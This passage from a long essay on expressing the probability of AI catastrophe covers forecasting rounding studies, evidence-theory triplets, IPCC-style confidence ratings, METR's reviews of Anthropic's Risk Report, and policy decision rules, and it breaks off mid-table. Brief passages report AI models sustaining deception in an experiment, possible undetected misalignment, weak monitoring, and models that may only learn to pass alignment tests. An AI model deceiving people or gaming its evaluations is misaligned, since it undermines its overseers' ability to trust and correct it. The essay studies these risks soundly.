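Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether making precise probabilities vaguer loses information. They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's entry in a series of tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The data covered 1,832 people who each made at least 25 predictions in a year, and 380 questions on subjects such as Russia's 2012 presidential election and North Korean nuclear tests.

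The forecasters had all given percentages. Friedman and colleagues rounded each one to the middle of a wider band, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and measured how much this worsened the Brier score. With three bands, for example, every forecast between 67% and 100% became 83.3%. If a group's average score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, they recorded a loss of 25%. The table gives the median loss across questions.

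| Forecasters | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Two bands correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which imply only that a claim is more likely true than false. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores started close to zero, where a small change is a large percentage. Still, rounding harmed the best forecasters most, and the pattern held across regions, topics and time horizons.

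Replacing an ordinary forecaster's numbers with seven well-defined terms loses very little information. But the calculation assumes that readers know exactly which band each term stands for and take the middle of it. Kennedy didn't know the bands, and neither did Kent's own colleagues. Most of the harm from using words probably comes from readers misunderstanding them rather than from the coarseness of the scale.

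These results carry over poorly to AI extinction. The average forecast came 76 days before the question closed, and the tournament's organizers had to write every question so that a judge could settle it. Friedman and colleagues say they can't tell from the data whether precision helps over several years. Most of the dispute about AI also concerns low probabilities, where many people's fine distinctions made their forecasts worse. Rounding forecasts below about 14% still hurt the superforecasters' scores, but it slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole, and improved it by 7.5% under the logarithmic score.

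In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%. An analyst using the seven-term scale would call both "remote", which would hide a disagreement that the numbers make obvious. But no result from the Good Judgment Project shows that anyone can tell 0.38% from 3% when the event is decades away. Numbers are better here at conveying what people believe than at making those beliefs more accurate, because improving accuracy requires outcomes to check the forecasts against.

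### How people respond to figures and ranges

Intelligence officials feared that numerical probabilities would add meaningless detail and make decision makers overconfident. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser registered their hypotheses in advance and tested the fear of overconfidence in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. If numbers create an illusion of rigor, people who see them should be more willing to support a proposed action and less interested in gathering more information first. Instead, people who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information.

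This is the best direct evidence against the claim that a figure makes an audience reckless, but how it applies to AI is unclear. In a military decision, the risky action is usually the proposed operation. In AI policy, a government could regard either halting development or continuing it as the risky action, so the same caution might favor either side. The experiments also don't show how people respond when the number is somebody's p(doom) and they can't ask an intelligence agency where it came from.

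Numbers did do harm when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves. Giving figures made them more overconfident, especially those who estimated worst. This result gives a better reason to decline than the one Hassabis offers, because the number may mislead the person who states it. Someone who produces a p(doom) for an interview may start to treat it as a finding.

Training might help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty. But researchers can measure this improvement only on questions with known answers, so it is unclear whether training that reduces overconfidence about military facts also reduces it about extinction.

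People who hold a range rather than a single number might worry that stating it will make them seem uninformed. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They gave readers figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, sometimes with a statement of uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little. The drop came mostly when readers were told vaguely that the true figure might be higher or lower, and was smaller when they were given a numerical range.

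The result is reassuring for anyone tempted to hide uncertainty, but the experiments tested measured quantities with fairly narrow ranges. In a range of 0.1% to 25% for human extinction, the top is 250 times the bottom. The experiments can't show whether readers would find such a range honest or remember only the 25%.

### Obama's "50/50"

Kay and King return most often to the Abbottabad raid. Before it, Barack Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the house at anything from about 30% to 95%. Obama said it was 50/50 and ordered the raid. Kay and King read "50/50" as his way of saying that bin Laden was either there or not and nobody in the room knew which, rather than as a probability of 0.5. Obama later gave them some support when he told the journalist Mark Bowden that the probabilities had disguised uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information.

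Chivers replies that people can obviously put numbers on such a question. Pakistan has about 32 million households. If bin Laden was certainly in the country, a household picked at random had a 1 in 32 million chance of being his, and analysts could raise that figure as they learned of sightings, online chatter or suspicious movements of goods.

To get from the base rate of 1 in 32 million to 50%, the evidence about this house had to be about 32 million times as likely if bin Laden lived there as if he didn't. To reach 30% it had to be about 14 million times as likely, and to reach 95%, about 600 million times. Nobody can look up such factors, so nearly all of the final figure came from judgment. Chivers is right that a number was available, but counting households gives it little support. Still, the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of only about 44 in odds, which is small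 compared with the factors needed to reach them from the base rate. By comparison, the skeptics and the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration started out about 330-fold apart.

The case favors telling the president the numbers, if the question is what best informs an audience. From estimates ranging from 30% to 95%, he could see that his advisers disagreed and that even the most doubtful of them saw nearly one chance in three. If they had all said "possibly", he would have learned neither. If he thought the raid was worth its dangers at any chance above 25%, he could have ordered it without deciding which adviser was right. At a threshold of 60%, he would have had to decide whom to believe, and calling the matter radically uncertain would not have helped him.

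On Kay and King's reading, Obama's own "50/50" is also an example of a misleading number. If he meant "I don't know", an aide who heard him could easily have written down 0.5, which is within the range of his advisers' estimates. He would have been clearer saying that he couldn't tell which of them to trust.

### Ngo's advice to people who say 90%

AI researcher Richard Ngo felt that a long debate he had with Eliezer Yudkowsky had gone badly. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), he blames a difference between two conventions. Some people follow what he calls inside view norms and report what their own model of the world implies, while others follow Knightian norms and first adjust for the possibility that their model has flaws or gaps they can't see. Under Knightian norms, someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still put the chance at 10%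 to 30%, because the subject is so poorly understood. Ngo uses "Knightian" more broadly than Frank Knight did, to include outcomes that nobody can conceive of. A commenter on the essay preferred the term "model error".

He illustrates the problem with an imagined conversation. One person says her credence in an AI catastrophe is 90%, and another asks how anyone could be so sure about something unprecedented. She answers that she sees vanishingly few plausible paths to survival. The other person replies that nobody can forecast such paths that well, and both get frustrated. She wanted to explain the case for worrying about AI, and the other person wanted to learn it, but the number led them to argue about forecasting instead.

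Ngo recommends making claims that listeners can engage with regardless of their views on unforeseen possibilities. A speaker should describe her model where she can, saying that she sees very few ways for humanity to survive rather than that everyone will die. When she makes a claim about the world, she should choose wording that would remain accurate if she allowed for somewhat more or less uncertainty. If she gives a figure, she should say whether it allows for what her model may have missed.

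Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, but she thinks there is a 40% chance that the model is missing something essential. She could report 54% catastrophe, 6% survival and 40% unknown, which is the format Ngo considers best. He admits that people, himself included, often add the unknown part to whichever answer doesn't have the burden of proof. Her probability of catastrophe is 54% if she counts the unknown part as survival, 94% if she counts it as catastrophe, and 90% if she ignores it. A listener who hears only one of these figures can't tell how she treated the unknown part.

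"Vanishingly few plausible paths" is itself vague, and Kent's colleagues would no doubt have disagreed about what it meant. Its advantage is that listeners will naturally ask which paths she has in mind, and the answer is informative, whereas after "90%" they will naturally ask how she can be so sure. Hassabis's "non-zero" lacks this advantage, because a listener can only ask for the number he has declined to give.

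Some readers thought Ngo had made the disagreement look too shallow. One cited the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks civilization has done well by taking an optimistic view of unforeseeable change and letting people act on their own judgment. The commenter thought Cowen would still have objected if Yudkowsky had said "at least 10%" instead of "more than 90%", because Cowen rejects Yudkowsky's whole way of reasoning about AI. Ngo granted that there are deep philosophical differences but doubted that they matter much once people discuss the details. He also maintains that disagreement about unforeseen possibilities seldom changes what anyone should do. That is doubtful for AI, since a government might accept a halt to development at a 90% risk and reject it at 10%.

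Another commenter objected to the assumption that uncertainty is reassuring. She may be unsure when and how advanced AI will arrive, and conclude that this uncertainty makes AI harder to control. A reply made the more general point that doubting one's model lowers p(doom) only if one would be more hopeful without it. In the example above, the 40% counts toward survival only for someone who already believes that unprecedented technologies usually turn out well.

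A third reader proposed that speakers keep the number and list the circumstances in which their model would fail. A speaker might say that she is 90% confident of disaster if a company builds AI that can coordinate research even a tenth as well as people do, provided that running many copies is cheap and that AI can improve itself a long way. A listener who doubts one of these conditions can then say so. The proposal is useful, but another reader pointed out that it covers only failures the speaker can describe. For example, the idea of AI improving itself might turn out to be the wrong way to think about the subject.

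One commenter set two conditions for refusing to give a number because of unforeseeable possibilities. The person refusing must be able to explain why AI risk in particular can't be predicted, and must not make confident forecasts about subjects that seem just as unpredictable. He gave the example of pinball, where nobody can predict the ball's path beyond a certain number of bounces, but a skilled player can keep it in play because he sees the whole table and can intervene at every moment. A person who says that nobody knows how dangerous AI is should therefore be able to specify what is unknown, and whether people could still correct the system as they went along.

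## What can experts report in place of a single probability?

An expert who won't give a probability of AI catastrophe can still report how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask for these two assessments. He analyzes the answers with evidence theory, a mathematical framework that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

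### A die with three unseen sides

Lohn starts from the difference between randomness and ignorance, which risk analysts call aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The roll of a fair die is random, so no amount of study will reveal which face will come up, but someone ignorant of what is written on the faces can find out by looking. Most real questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. In one experiment Lohn cites, AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time. That figure describes randomness, but experts are still ignorant about when a model would start deceiving people and how society would respond. Lohn expects ignorance to remain the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe for some time.

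Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and want to know how likely a star is on the next roll. You know that at least one side in six has a star, so the weight of the evidence for a star is 1/6. Lohn calls the weight of the evidence for a claim its Belief. Two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars. That gives a Plausibility of 4/6, which is one minus the weight of the evidence against the claim. You might also guess that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, and put the probability at 1/3.

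The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides. If you looked at them, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

The two Beliefs needn't add up to one, unlike the probabilities of a star and no star. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses a man of murder. Her testimony gives the jury a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt. The other 0.2 is the chance that she is unreliable, in which case her testimony isn't evidence either way, so it doesn't support his innocence. Similarly, someone who finds the case for AI catastrophe 20% convincing doesn't thereby have an 80% convincing case against it.

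### One percentage, many triplets

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is her certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N her certainty that it won't, and I her ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief in catastrophe is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability from a triplet, Lohn uses the formula

p = C / (C + N),

which gives 1/3 for the die.

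In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried experts began with a median estimate of 25%. Lohn points out that both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] produce that figure. An expert with the first triplet claims to have all the relevant evidence, and most of it counts against catastrophe. An expert with the second has hardly any evidence either way, and her Plausibility is 0.997. A policymaker would want to know which expert gave the estimate but couldn't tell from "25%" alone.

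The example's arithmetic is less convincing. The second triplet describes a die with a thousand sides, of which someone has seen one star and three blanks. Lohn's formula assumes that a quarter of the other 996 sides are stars too. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 0.001 + 0.996/2, or about 50%. A Bayesian who began by treating every proportion of stars as equally likely would get 33%. All three methods give 25% for the first triplet, because it contains no ignorance.

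In a footnote, Lohn says that ignorance acts as a prior probability of 0.5 in his formula. This is true if the expert starts at even odds and multiplies them by C/N, which is one third here. But this method gives four observed sides as much influence as a thousand with the same ratio.

The formula also fails at the extremes. Lohn suggests that some people who say "25%" mean that their evidence for catastrophe has a strength of 0.25 and that they have no evidence against it. The formula turns their triplet, [0.25, 0, 0.75], into a probability of 100%. For someone with no evidence either way, whose triplet is [0, 0, 1], it requires dividing zero by zero.

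Lohn uses the formula to argue that the skeptics and the worried experts could have had the same Belief in catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the skeptics a probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the worried experts 25%. The two groups would disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe and how much they don't know. If they instead split their ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the same triplets would give 25% and 50%, so most of the 250-fold difference comes from the formula. Lohn doesn't think the two groups really had equal Beliefs, since they reasoned from different past cases, but nobody asked them how strong they thought the evidence was on each side.

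This problem arises when an analyst tries to derive a triplet from a stated p(doom) or convert a triplet back into a p(doom). It doesn't affect an expert who gives her triplet directly.

### Combining experts at 15% and 20%

Policymakers usually hear from several experts, so Lohn also considers how to combine their views. In his example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. An analyst doing this has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

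If the remaining weights represent ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The combined evidence fails to support catastrophe only if neither expert's evidence supports it, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Belief in catastrophe is therefore 0.32. Its Plausibility is 1, because neither expert has any evidence against it.

If each expert puts the remaining weight on no catastrophe, their assessments partly conflict. The weight on which they agree that catastrophe will happen is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the weight on which they agree that it won't is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, which comes from multiplying each expert's weight on catastrophe by the other's weight on no catastrophe and adding the results. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict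 and divides the other weights by their sum, 0.71. Belief becomes 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and Plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains.

An analyst might also consider the experts only 30% reliable. She would then multiply their certainties by 0.3 and count the rest as ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. These rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. When they interpret the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which for two experts means multiplying their figures, taking square roots and rescaling the results to add up to one.

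| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but the experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but the experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
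| 30% reliable, and sharing the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two statements can give a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32 and a Plausibility from 0.042 to 1, depending on the analyst's choices. Under Dempster's rule, trusting the experts less raises Belief in catastrophe from 0.042 to 0.078, because they had assigned most of their committed belief to catastrophe not happening.

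The 0.042 is also well below either expert's estimate. Bayes' rule gives the same figure if both experts started at 50% and independent evidence lowered their estimates to 15% and 20%. If they had started at 1% and independent evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' rule would give 81%. An analyst who knows only the final percentages can't tell whether the experts' evidence counts for or against catastrophe. Asking about the two kinds of evidence separately, as Lohn recommends, would settle this.

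People who study AI risk mostly read the same papers and follow the same incidents, so logarithmic pooling seems the most suitable way to combine their probabilities. Treating their estimates as independent would count the same evidence many times.

### Zadeh's doctors and Pearl's objection

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who published the best-known example in the 1980s. One doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% certain of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards the others and treats the tumor as certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

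Two AI experts could produce the same result. Suppose one is 99% certain that AI progress will stall and the other is 99% certain that AI will make everyone rich, and each gives the remaining 1% to extinction. Dempster's rule then makes extinction certain. But this result depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. If she first merges the other two outcomes into "no catastrophe", the same rule puts extinction at about 0.01%.

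Defenders of Dempster's rule can reply that the doctors caused the problem by giving zero to each other's diagnosis, and that a Bayesian who took those zeros literally would also conclude that the patient has a tumor. If each doctor had put 98% on the favored diagnosis and kept 1% for ignorance, Belief in a tumor would be only 1.5%. This is a good defense, but it means the final answer can depend on whether an expert reserved one percentage point for ignorance.

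Yager's rule treats nearly all of the doctors' disagreement as ignorance, which seems more sensible. However, the result can depend on the order in which an analyst combines the experts' opinions. Suppose two experts are certain of catastrophe and a third is certain there will be none. If she combines the two who agree and then adds the third, she ends with complete ignorance, but if she starts with two who disagree and then adds the other, she ends with certainty of catastrophe. She can avoid this by combining all three at once.

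Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to develop probabilistic reasoning in AI, made a more basic objection. He interpreted Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. A jury might care about proof, but a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs some idea of how likely the catastrophe is. Lohn quotes Pearl's 1990 remark that Belief and Plausibility offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but Pearl went on to argue in the same paper that the methods for turning this evidence into beliefs people can act on don't use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods do as well. He also found that updating Beliefs can violate basic patterns of reasoning and leave people with a poor basis for decisions.

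Pearl's criticism weakens the combination rules most. A policymaker can still ask Lohn's two extra questions, about how strong the evidence is on each side, without multiplying anything.

### Likelihood and confidence as separate ratings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change separates likelihood from confidence. In its reports, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. The panel also rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. It doesn't treat this rating as a probability, and it usually gives a likelihood only when its confidence is high.

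This lets them report what they know without giving a number. In 2013 the panel called a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation this century "very unlikely". In 2021 it reported only medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100. It also wrote that a sea level rise approaching two meters by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high, and gave that figure low confidence. Readers learn how well scientists understand the ocean and the ice sheets, but they can no longer tell whether the scientists put the chance of a circulation collapse nearer to 1% or 20%, which somebody planning for it would want to know.

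A single confidence rating still combines different kinds of doubt. Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed their three dimensions (reliability of the evidence, range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information) because each matters to decisions differently. Suppose an intelligence agency puts the chance that a suspect is in a house at 50%. If an informant will report tomorrow, the estimate is very responsive and a commander may do well to wait, but waiting gains nothing if nobody expects news, even if the present evidence is equally weak. In their survey experiments, each dimension separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions.

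An expert could describe the risk of human extinction from AI in these terms. The evidence is unreliable, since there are no past cases. Reasonable estimates differ by at least a factor of 100, judging by the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Responsiveness is moderate, since the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey would raise their estimates if AI progress up to 2030 were rapid. This description is more useful than "low confidence", because a government can see from it what it might learn and when. But it takes a paragraph to say, and there is no obvious way to combine the three parts.

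The risk researcher Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, would attach a rating of "strength of knowledge" to a probability. Lohn quotes Aven's view that uncertainty should replace probability in the definition of risk, but Aven still uses probabilities to describe risk. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, explain how the two fit together. An assessor might say that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, meaning that she considers this at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and no more likely than one head in one toss. She then rates the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak.

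Aven and his colleague Roger Flage count knowledge as weak if it rests on heavily simplified assumptions, if data are missing or unreliable, if experts disagree, or if people understand the phenomenon poorly. Knowledge about AI extinction meets all four conditions, so a rating of "weak" is easy to justify. But the superforecasters' low estimate and the experts' higher one would both get that rating, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Wilson and colleagues stress that the rating doesn't measure the quality of the assessor's work. A careful study of a subject with little data may be rated lower than a careless study of a subject with plenty.

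Even where data are plentiful, people often don't report uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of whether AI hiring tools are fair and found that 75% of the time the results came without any estimate of how much they might vary.

### How AI risk reports word their conclusions

Based on evidence published before December 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that current AI systems lack the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. Its executive summary doesn't put a probability on losing control. The report also separates risks with robust evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from those for which people have to rely on theory, modeling and laboratory studies. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed to this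 second edition, with Kapoor as one of the writers and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

Bengio and colleagues' summary uses words like "likely" and "plausible" without giving them numerical ranges, and has no separate scale for confidence. It calls it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. In Lohn's terms, all three outcomes have high Plausibility, but the summary doesn't state the Belief in any of them. Bengio and colleagues partly make up for this with four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and with forecasts of AI's abilities from the Forecasting Research Institute. They do use numbers, then, but for questions that can be checked against later events.

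AI companies' own reports address the danger more directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (harmful goals that affect their behavior across many situations) that nobody has noticed. Four claims support this conclusion. Each rates such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on a different consideration, such as experience with earlier models or the results of an alignment assessment.

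Verbal grades avoid false precision, but they don't avoid the problem that Dempster's rule and logarithmic pooling were meant to solve, and they make it harder to notice. How strongly two claims graded "unlikely" and two graded "somewhat unlikely" support a conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on whether the claims share evidence. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the four claims rest on independent evidence and the assessor starts from even odds, together they imply a probability of about 1.8%. If all four rest on the same evidence, logarithmic pooling gives about 27%.

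METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment of this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

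The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This explanation may be the most useful part of the review, because readers can see from it that the verdict could stop being true as the models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. A probability of 0.1% would not have conveyed that. But nobody can tell from "low" whether the reviewers meant one chance in 100 or one in 100,000, and people who would accept the second risk might well refuse the first.

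Jurkovic and colleagues also disclosed that their review was "relatively lightweight", that they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Because of examples that the public version left out, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a rating of evidence also depends on how much of it the raters are allowed to see.

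METR has used this format for other risks. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was "very low". In November, with much more access to private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It added that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, which a single probability of catastrophe would not have conveyed.

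A two-part verdict can also stay intact when others report it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) covered the October review under a heading that included both the doubts about methodology and the agreement that risk was low.

### Do these formats need less evidence than a probability?

The numbers in Lohn's triplets come from experts, who have no more evidence for them than for their p(doom)s. Lohn accepts this. He writes that probabilities and his alternatives are "both attempts to quantify the unknowable", and thinks policymakers should be equally skeptical of both. He prefers the triplet mainly because he thinks it communicates better. Jackson and colleagues, including Lohn, list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as another obstacle to modeling AI risk.

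The figure for ignorance may be even harder to justify than a probability. Lohn suggests asking an expert what fraction of the information needed for the assessment she has. For the die, the fraction is one half, because it has six sides and you have seen three. But nobody knows how many outcomes AI could have. Writing stories about unimagined catastrophes, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, may uncover a few more, but it can't show how many remain. An expert who says her ignorance is 0.7 is therefore estimating how much she is missing without being able to describe it, as a forecaster does when she chooses a probability for a catch-all.

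Triplets are also harder to test. A forecaster who gives a 1% probability to many checkable events will look poorly calibrated if a tenth of them happen. One who answers [0, 0, 1] every time can't be wrong, since her Belief is always zero and her Plausibility always one. Lohn thinks Belief and Plausibility might turn out less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. They might also turn out more accurate, if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the claim itself. That is plausible for a witness whose past statements the police can check, but less so for experts on AI extinction, because a good record on short-run questions doesn't show whose long-run estimate to trust.

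Verdicts in words have the same problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. If so, METR's verdict of "low" is also an expert judgment based on little evidence, and it is no better founded than a percentage would be.

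Statements about the evidence itself are easier to justify, because anyone can check whether there are past cases, how far informed people disagree, and whether a company tested its monitoring or merely described it. "The evidence is weak" is therefore much better supported than "5%" or "a Belief of 0.03". A person who declines to give a p(doom) can say the evidence is weak without contradicting herself, and she can be specific, as METR was about what kept the risk low.

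But a rating of the evidence can't replace a judgment of how likely the event is. Knowledge about an alien invasion next year is also weak, but few people would therefore fear one as much as they fear AI. To distinguish the two, somebody has to say at least roughly which is more likely. Plausibility doesn't help much. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead governments to act more aggressively. However, Plausibility can be high simply because there is no evidence against something, so even a newly invented danger has a Plausibility of 1 until someone finds a reason to doubt it.

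## How can a government choose a policy without a probability?

A government that has no probability for AI catastrophe still has to decide whether companies may keep building more capable systems. Economists, philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several rules for such decisions. The rules rely on how good or bad each outcome would be, and most of their supporters hope to apply them without stating how likely each outcome is.

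Suppose a government can let AI development proceed or restrict it, and AI will be either safe or dangerous. Officials score the four possible results on a single scale of how well the country fares.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +10 | −1000 |
| Restrict | +4 | −100 |

Restricting AI lowers the country's score by six points if AI is safe, because the country misses some of the benefits. If AI is dangerous, restrictions prevent nine tenths of the damage. The scores are invented, and real officials would struggle to agree on them.

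### Break-even points, worst cases and regrets

With break-even analysis, officials calculate how likely danger would have to be for restriction to pay off. If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected values are

Proceed: 10(1 − p) − 1000p = 10 − 1010p

Restrict: 4(1 − p) − 100p = 4 − 104p.

These are equal when p is 6/906, or about 0.66%, and restriction is better at any higher probability. Officials then only have to judge whether the probability is above or below that figure. Someone whose range is 1% to 30% can support restriction without narrowing that range, but someone whose range is 0.1% to 25% can't decide this way, because the range includes 0.66%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster's 0.38% would favor not restricting, while the median expert's 3% would favor restriction.

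The break-even point depends heavily on the scores. If safe AI were worth 100 points instead of 10, the break-even point would rise to 9.6%. If safe AI were still worth 10 but restrictions reduced the damage only to −900, it would be 5.7%. People who agree about the danger may therefore still disagree about restricting AI, because they differ on the benefits or on how well restrictions work.

Officials can sometimes choose a policy without a probability. Cass Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the rule is worthwhile. He grants that this reasoning doesn't help with a technology that could cause extinction and whose costs and benefits could each range from nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

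A government that follows maximin chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it chooses restriction, because −100 is better than −1000. The other scores make no difference, so it would still choose restriction even if safe AI were worth a million points, or if restrictions improved the worst outcome by only one point.

Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. Officials work out each policy's regret, which is how much worse it would do than the best available policy in each state. If AI is safe, restricting has a regret of 6. If AI is dangerous, proceeding has a regret of 900. Officials choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is restriction again.

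Adding a bad option can reverse this rule's recommendation, a defect that a lobbyist could exploit. Suppose someone adds a third policy, racing ahead without any safety work, that yields +1000 if AI is safe and −2000 if it is dangerous. The largest regrets are now 990 for proceeding, 996 for restricting and 1900 for racing, so minimax regret switches to proceeding, even though nobody wants to race and the other two policies have not changed.

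### A weight for the worst case

The legal scholar Daniel Farber thinks maximin is too blunt when precautions are expensive. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, sees more promise in a rule called α-maxmin. Officials choose a number α between 0 and 1 and score each policy as

α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome.

An α of 1 gives maximin, and an α of 0 counts only the best outcomes. At an α of 0.1, proceeding scores −91 and restricting scores −6.4. The two policies tie when α is 6/906, or about 0.66%, which is also the break-even probability.

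α is a weight on each policy's worst outcome, whichever state of the world causes it, so it differs from a probability, which applies to a particular state. In this example, the calculation is the same as it would be if α were the probability that AI is dangerous, because both policies do worst if AI is dangerous and best if it is safe.

Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, illustrates the difference. The chance of drawing black is between 0 and 2/3, so at an α of 0.75 a bet on black scores 1/6 and ranks below a bet on red, which scores 1/3. The chance of drawing red or yellow is between 1/3 and 1, so a bet on red or yellow scores 1/2 and ranks below a bet on black or yellow, which scores 2/3. Most people make these choices, and no single probability of black is consistent with both.

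It is less clear what α measures. Farber describes it as a balance between hopes and fears. But he also quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who thinks the weight on the worst case could reflect concern about the size of the threat, pessimism, and "possibly any hunch" about which probabilities are more plausible. If α reflects such hunches, it is partly a judgment of likelihood.

One check is whether officials use the same α for different dangers. Suppose they use 0.1 for AI and one in a million for an alien invasion that would be just as bad. Only a belief that the invasion is less likely could justify the difference. If they use 0.1 for both, they have to take aliens as seriously as AI. Farber's version avoids this problem because officials first decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and then how optimistic to be. He likes these questions because politicians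 and the public can understand them, and because they let elected officials make the value judgments that experts might otherwise bury in technical analysis.

That is an advantage, but α doesn't help much when the worst case is this bad. Anyone who gives the worst case a weight of even 1% will choose restriction, and few people could say whether the weight they give it is above or below the 0.66% threshold.

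Farber also describes a more elaborate model by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, in which the decision maker weights each possible probability by how believable it is, then adjusts for a dislike of not knowing which is right. Farber notes that the model requires numerical weights. Someone with no grounds for a probability of AI catastrophe is unlikely to have better grounds for choosing these weights.

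### When restriction can also end in disaster

In the example so far, restriction can't lead to the worst outcome. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which AI is safe and a pandemic arrives that only advanced AI could stop.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | AI is safe and needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +10 | −1000 | +10 |
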